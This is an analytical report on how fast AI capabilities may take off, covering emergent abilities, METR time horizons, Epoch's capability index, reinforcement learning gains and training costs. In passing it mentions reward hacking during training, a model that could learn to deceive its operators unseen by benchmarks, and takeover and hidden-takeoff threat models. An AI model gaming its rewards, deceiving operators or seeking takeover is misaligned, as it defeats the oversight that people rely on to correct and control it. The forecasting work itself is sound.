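Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), described abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning and certain coding tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and above that size they do far better. If most abilities arrive this way, the next model could acquire a dangerous one without warning.

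Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in benchmark performance might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact match jump sharply, while the probability a model gives the correct text improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found no such jumps on most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and produced similar jumps in vision networks through their experimental design.

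The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that the jumps are a mirage and lists other tasks with jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

Du and colleagues objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some smooth metrics don't measure the skill in question. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good,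 although neither model knows anything about the questions.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, an ability appeared once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a later review, quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point." It also reports a more skeptical finding by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the supposedly new abilities to models' memory, linguistic knowledge and capacity to learn from examples in the prompt.

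The choice of metric therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all. For the risk of a sudden takeoff, it matters more whether anyone can see a jump coming. A ten-step attack on a computer network works only if all ten steps succeed, so a jump in the exact-match score is a real change in what the model can do. But a researcher who tracked the success rate per step would have seen that change coming. A jump that happens when the loss falls below some threshold is harder to anticipate, because scaling laws help forecast the loss, but nobody knows at what loss a new ability will appear until some model has it.

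### How METR and Epoch measure progress

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and their scores differ too little to show which is better. Two measures cover longer periods.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes people, a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it relies mostly on an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

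For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party reading of METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6 and a predicted success rate of about two-thirds on a four-hour task.

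A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An AI with that horizon has about an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

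The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines existing tests, 41 benchmarks in one recent version. No AI model has been run on all of them, so Epoch links the benchmarks through models that have been run on several. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time, and an AI model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

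A single ECI score means nothing on its own, but Epoch AI intends equal gains in points to represent equal improvements. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch's paper on the method, reports that scores rise linearly over time, although the calculation doesn't use dates or training compute. Linear growth in ECI scores and exponential growth in METR's horizon are therefore similar findings in different units.

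### The two series and where METR's tasks ran out

METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds. The table compares later horizons with Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 142 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 147 |
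| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

In January 2026, METR published horizons from a larger set of 228 tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would multiply by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year, respectively.

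The measured rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend although no model had changed. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under 3 hours to over 12 hours. METR (2026), by a main author of METR's original study, states that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

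On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The mistake had therefore inflated the horizons of the best models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The last three rows of the table include it.

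An analysis by METR (2026) found that the longest horizon estimates are also fragile. When the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the analyst suspected that the difference came from the small number of tasks.

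By then METR had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough. None takes people longer than 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In February, METR (2026) reported that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. On May 8, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October 6, METR had logged no further update on its page. The longest series on AI progress therefore became unreliable just as Anthropic released the model most discussed as a possible jump.

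### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score also rose faster after April 2024, by about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before, although its early data are very uncertain. A later Epoch analysis found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

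The sharpest rise in the public record came when reasoning models first appeared. The best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about two years. This is a better example of a jump than most emergent abilities, because it raised a general index and set a new record. But it took six months, and the next models continued from there at a steady pace.

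Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully in April 2026. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

Epoch fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. The others were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend at one point, a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola, y = a + b / (t₀ − t), goes to infinity at the date t₀, so it represents a "singularity". Because Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, a straight line for that measure already means exponential growth in the horizon itself.

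A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch scored each type of curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Epoch fitted a curve to the AI models up to a certain date, predicted scores over the next six months and recorded the error. It then added one more observation and repeated this. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would have predicted best, and its conclusions held under all four ways it tried of choosing which models to include.

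Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggested that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, and that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

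The test, which used data up to April 2026, could not clearly determine the shape of the acceleration. On each of the three measures, several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. Two straight lines describe a single speedup that is already over, while a hyperbola describes one in which progress speeds up further progress, so they have very different consequences for takeoff. The result may also not generalize beyond mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and developers have tried hardest to improve performance.

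### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The claim that it made eight months of progress in two comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

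With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Two months at the faster rate bring as much progress as eight to nine months at the earlier rate. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Opus 4.6, the ratio was only 1.9. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on the score of Mythos Preview, which is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for that model.

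In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd made a smaller estimate from a later chart, in which Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months. He also reported that outsiders had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and got a score of about 161, close to the public trend. This is plausible given Epoch's own scores for OpenAI's models, which were 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23.

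Todd added that even 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Anthropic used the improved version from October 2024, which scores 134 on Epoch's scale. If the other fixed point was still GPT-5 at 150, this error stretched the scale and inflated every score above 150. It would not change the ratio of 4.3, because stretching the scale steepens both lines by the same factor.

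A commenter under Todd's article pointed out that both readings use the same Anthropic data, so they are not independent measurements. They differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos Preview with. It was far ahead of Anthropic's previous models, but Anthropic had been behind, with Opus 4.5 three points below Google's best model in November 2025, so part of the leap was catching up. The leap is still relevant, since a company that overtakes its rivals might also start by catching up. Todd thought Anthropic's index probably gives more weight to coding and long independent tasks, which matter more for automating AI research, and he would watch it more closely than Epoch's.

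METR's measure could not settle the question. Todd estimated from the AECI that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well beyond METR's longest task. He considered four explanations for the leap:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep doing. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
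- The model learned general skills of planning and correcting errors, so it would continue to gain faster on long tasks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Later models give this some support. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, scored only 155.9 on the ECI. If the frontier had kept gaining 67 points a year, it would have risen by about 28 between April and September. Instead it rose by about 4, to 166, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*). The two indexes differ, but not enough to account for that gap. A milder speedup may well be real. Globaia reports that METR's review inside Anthropic later in 2026 found the company improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

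### Which trend the fast scenario predicts

The evidence so far covers three patterns that people often confuse. The table shows how long progress would take under each to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one (about a year of full-time work), which is a little over seven doublings.

| Pattern | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential: the horizon doubles every 196 days | About 4 years | Fits METR's data from 2019 to 2025 |
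| Faster exponential: it doubles every 89 to 131 days | About 1.8 to 2.6 years | Fits METR's data since 2023 or 2024 |
| Break: it multiplies within weeks, or the doubling time keeps shrinking | Weeks to months | Not clearly visible on public measures |

In the fast scenario, the trend breaks only late, once AI does most of the work of improving AI or a missing piece of general intelligence is found. Until then, progress could follow either exponential. The gradual view also allows for a faster exponential, since doubling times shrank in the fastest takeoff that Christiano found plausible. The speedup since 2024 therefore does little to distinguish the two views. But it means a gradual takeoff could leave people much less time than the original seven-month doubling trend suggested.

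The smooth benchmark record is evidence against the idea that AI progress generally comes in jumps, since even the largest break in it, the arrival of reasoning models, took half a year. But as in the 2021 debate, the record helps little in judging whether there is a single distant threshold.

Some people expect growth in METR's time horizon to speed up even without AI improving AI, because an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. Another commenter under Todd's article had come to doubt this, arguing that a junior software developer who can finish a task of several weeks with little supervision is not automatically as good as a senior developer at guiding a project that lasts years. If longer tasks need new skills, the horizon's growth could stay at a constant rate or slow down. *METR Time Horizons* estimated the recent growth at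 about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

### What benchmarks cannot show

Benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require little knowledge of an existing project. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's rating of how messy its original tasks were. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

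A model with a high benchmark score may therefore still be far from able to do an employee's work. In November 2026, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the ECI. This makes an early takeoff less likely than the scores alone suggest. But usefulness could still rise suddenly if the last obstacles in messy work disappear at about the same time.

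In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that human time is an arbitrary scale of difficulty, because one could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that takes 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might succeed at half of each. This is a good reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally, but a weaker objection to the trend, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. Still, the growth rate changed when METR changed its tasks.

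An index can also hide a jump in a single skill. The ECI averages many skills, and Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model could suddenly learn to break into computer systems or deceive its operators while its general score rose by an ordinary amount. Neither the ECI nor METR's horizon measures how much a model contributes to building the next one. That contribution could rise smoothly past the point where AI progress sustains itself, and the scores would start rising faster only afterwards.

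A takeoff that lasted a few days inside one company would be over before it appeared on METR's public graph of time horizons. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

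## Gains from reinforcement learning

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning (RL), brought the largest break from the trend in benchmark scores. Until 2024, companies had improved their language models mostly by pretraining them with more compute. OpenAI then trained o1, which it previewed in September 2024, by having it practice on problems and rewarding correct answers. Large gains followed within months, on hardware the companies already had. This is the closest any development since 2020 has come to the breakthrough in the fast scenario.

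### How a model learns from checked answers

Most leading developers keep their training methods secret. The main exception is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems for 10,400 steps. Each step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 different answers to each of 32 problems. It writes out its reasoning first and then gives a final answer in a fixed format.
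2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution, and in coding it runs tests. It doesn't grade the reasoning.
3. The program compares each score r with the scores of all 16 answers to the same problem, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A become less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

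Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model gets 4 of its 16 answers right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage (A) of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

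DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult US mathematics contest for high school students, without being shown examples of good reasoning. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both the score and the typical answer length jumped.

### Why longer reasoning multiplies the gain

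Before reasoning models, it was hard to make good use of extra computing power on a single question. One method was to have a model answer many times and submit its most common answer. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides, reports that this raised the score of a model called Minerva on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but that the gains stopped before 100 attempts. A model that has learned to notice its mistakes and start again can benefit from much more time. RL therefore makes a model better at a given length of reasoning and also makes longer reasoning worthwhile.

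The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) had helped models mostly by letting them reason productively for longer. In his example, RL let the model make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning, which accounted for most of the improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement to longer reasoning, assuming that model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra training.

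Longer reasoning also costs money every time someone uses the model, while a company pays for training once. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's Olympiad model for hours, and models can now run for days or weeks with software that keeps them working. He also noted that tests for dangerous abilities typically use less than $100 of computing, while a government could easily spend $10 million. A company with many chips could therefore see abilities in its own model that outside testers miss, which makes a hidden lead somewhat more plausible.

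### AlphaGo Zero as a precedent

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had raised similar questions in 2017, when it learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and was superhuman after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from different companies, which would keep any one project from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge, used a simpler design than its predecessor and played better. In two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any professional, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

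Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, and expected broad ability to require complicated combinations of many such tools. His question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across all the tasks in the economy, and success at Go is little evidence of that. Yudkowsky himself granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. A Go program can generate as many games as needed and always determine who won, whereas most work offers neither advantage.

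Language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design and a lot of compute beat many specialized programs. RL on reasoning is also a simple method that works across several fields. DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning, but it started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated knowledge.

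### How RL filled the training budget

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were still spending little on RL and that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" (quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, May 2025). He called this a unique "crossover point" because a powerful new method was still early on its scaling curve. A year later, however, the coding software company Cursor claimed in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had used more compute for training after pretraining than for pretraining itself.

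| Model | Date | RL compute compared with pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | Perhaps 1% | Ord, as a rough guess |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 20% | Epoch AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | Perhaps 10%, or ten times o1's | Ord, as a rough guess |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal | Ord, from a chart by xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than pretraining | Cursor |

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from RL and other later training. It is not certain which base models OpenAI used, and Epoch AI thought that o3 might be based on GPT-4.1.

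RL compute could grow this fast only because it started small. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for RL, and each new model gets ten times as much RL compute as the last. Two models later, RL would use 100 units, as much as the original model's pretraining.

| Tenfold steps | RL | Total | Total compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
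| 1 | 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

If a company starts with RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase in RL adds little to total training compute, and the second brings RL level with pretraining. The third multiplies total compute by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. A company that starts at 0.01% can make four tenfold increases before RL matches pretraining. OpenAI took about four months for the tenfold step from o1 to o3, and at that pace two steps would take eight months. If pretraining compute also grows fourfold a year, as total training compute has, RL would need about ten months to catch up from 1%. Epoch AI predicted that RL would catch up within about a year and that RL compute could then grow only as fast as total compute.

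### Evidence for a sudden takeoff

RL on reasoning weakens the claim that large gains have to wait for new hardware. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times more pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and around 10 times more to match it on mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute. If ordinary algorithmic progress is worth a factor of about 2.5 a year, a tenfold gain equals about two and a half years of it. However, people measure the two differently, and Epoch considers its estimate very uncertain.

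A company that found another method like this could take several tenfold steps in a few months without building anything that outsiders would notice. An AI that did research might find such methods more often. Yudkowsky described this software route to a takeoff, but he expected the gains to help the AI find more of them, which the gains from RL did not obviously do. The gains from RL were worth a few years of progress, after which further gains cost as much as those from any other kind of scaling.

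### Evidence against it

Every company that learned the method could take advantage of the unused hardware. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and some later developers needed even less compute. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia reached scores similar to o1's with RL that took less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, after training the model on reasoning written by DeepSeek's model. A new method gives a lasting lead only if it stays secret and competitors don't train their models on the output of models that use it.

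RL also makes poor use of compute. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word fragment it predicts. In RL, it may write thousands of fragments and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

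Ord estimated the practical cost from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3:

- Giving a model 100 times as much reasoning at run time typically raises its score on a benchmark such as AIME from 20% to 80%.
- Giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.
- Other researchers had estimated that 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth 1,000 times as much reasoning at run time. Matching it with RL takes twice as many tenfold steps, or 1,000,000 times as much compute.

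For Grok 4, a scale-up of that size would take five new data centers for every chip in the existing one, plus five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one more tenfold increase to bring gains, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had read his slopes off a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. Better algorithms can also make the slopes steeper. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as much with each tenfold increase in compute as the method DeepSeek used. If the slope doubled for the largest models too, Ord's 1,000,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to 1,000-fold. That would still take five years if compute grew fourfold a year, so RL compute alone looks unlikely to produce a sudden jump even on the more optimistic figures.

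The cost of long reasoning falls quickly, so it is less of a barrier than it seems. Epoch reports that an OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, and that another needed 5 million in December. Epoch estimated that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but warned that the small, cheap models behind this fall may do better on benchmarks than in real use. New abilities still start out expensive. A takeoff that depended on one would need many chips to run the models, which favors whoever already owns them.

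### Did progress slow once RL caught up?

The early-2026 LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* expected growth in horizons to slow once RL filled the budget, and it estimated the effect of a one-off catch-up. If horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they end up roughly ten times longer than they would have been, which is about two extra years of progress at the old pace. The post gives 2027 as a guess for when growth would be fully back on the seven-month trend. A commenter thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its old slope after o3.

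METR's series cannot settle this, because its tasks became too short to measure the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rough substitute. Its best score rose from 153 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 17 points a year. Five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched, so a return to seven-month doublings would mean about 9 points a year. The slowdown had therefore not arrived by September. The last four points took a little over four months, or about 12 a year, but adding or removing one model would change that figure a lot.

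The forecast may still come true in 2027. It assumed that RL would run out of room to grow, but that room has since increased because companies have become better at RL, as Epoch argued, and their total budgets have grown. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* (May 2026) says that the company and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. The index also combines the effects of RL, pretraining and longer reasoning, so its rise doesn't refute Ord's view that RL itself had become expensive.

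### Tasks without a checker

Gains from RL have been largest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's test for acceleration covered mostly such tasks, but an earlier Epoch comparison was broader. Only about 10% of its benchmarks showed essentially no gain from reasoning models, but a creative fiction benchmark was among those that barely improved. Epoch added that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, so they probably make RL look more general than it is.

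The most direct experiment is in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy trained on mathematics, with a checker scoring its answers. Another trained on open-ended conversation, with scores from a reward model, a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer.

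| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Practice on checkable problems carried over only partly to conversation, and a model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored about the same there. Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. The model that practiced conversation matched the one trained on checkable problems in mathematics and code without ever seeing a correct answer. The models had a few billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and another AI judged the conversations. The experiment also provides little evidence about projects that last weeks.

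Reward models are much more prone than checkers to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to score higher without doing the task better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers therefore did not use reward models for reasoning tasks. They later used one to improve the model's general helpfulness, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. If a company can safely use a reward model only briefly, it cannot scale up that training a million times.

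Researchers are trying to get around this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites several recent papers that use written rubrics or AI judges as rewards, or no checker at all. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) proposes turning tasks such as summarizing into a game in which one participant is secretly a spy. Participants do better when they attract less suspicion, and the program can check who identified the spy because it assigned the role. This removes the need for a judge, but winning the game may not be the same as writing a good summary. OpenAI's Olympiad model, which wrote proofs that no program could check, is the strongest sign that developers can extend RL beyond easily checked answers.

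A takeover might not require skill at everything. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster or an attack on a computer network succeeds, so RL could make a model very good at optimizing code and hacking while its judgment in politics or long-term planning improved slowly. AI research is only partly easy to check. A computer can quickly score a change that speeds up training, but the results of choosing a line of research may take months to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected ideas would have produced.

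## Training costs and the chance of a small hidden project

Reinforcement learning brought large gains for little extra compute, but developers applied it to models that had been expensive to pretrain. A small hidden project would also have to pay for pretraining or find a way around it. Training costs are therefore most relevant to the premise that a small or hidden project can reach the decisive capability.

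### What frontier models cost to train

OpenAI reported that it trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers have since become more secretive, so outsiders estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, or more crudely from benchmark scores. Epoch AI publishes such estimates and grades its confidence in them.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the figure |
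|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate |

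From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold in five years, or a little over four times a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Costs rose more slowly, because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's cost data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. These costs include only the energy and the share of the hardware's price that the run used up.

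Cunningham and colleagues call data on training compute since 2024 scarce. In late September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was by then over a year old. Outsiders have no comparable estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026.

The number of chips companies have gives some idea of how large a training run they could have done. Nvidia's H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Running 200,000 of them for three months at 40% of their top speed would take a training run to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than double Grok 4's total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI used the fewest of the five developers covered, about 600,000. Several companies could have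 done a run of that size in 2026, but this doesn't show that any did.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

Final training runs account for a small part of what developers spend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly contribute to a public model. Epoch AI found similar ratios for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, by comparing each company's reported spending on compute with the estimated cost of the models it released one quarter later. The ratio was also similar for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

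The final training run can shrink even while total spending on compute grows. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Researchers' pay adds to the expense. An older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite put it at about a third of the cost of training a model.

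Fast followers spend less than leaders partly because they can copy a published recipe and skip most of the experiments. A project that wants to overtake everyone has to find its own recipe.

### The argument against a basement project

These costs suggest that nobody will build the decisive system in a basement. The argument has four steps:

1. Ability at the frontier depends mostly on compute, for experiments as well as for the final run.
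2. Reaching the frontier therefore costs billions of dollars.
3. Very few organizations can spend that much.
4. An organization that spends that much cannot hide it.

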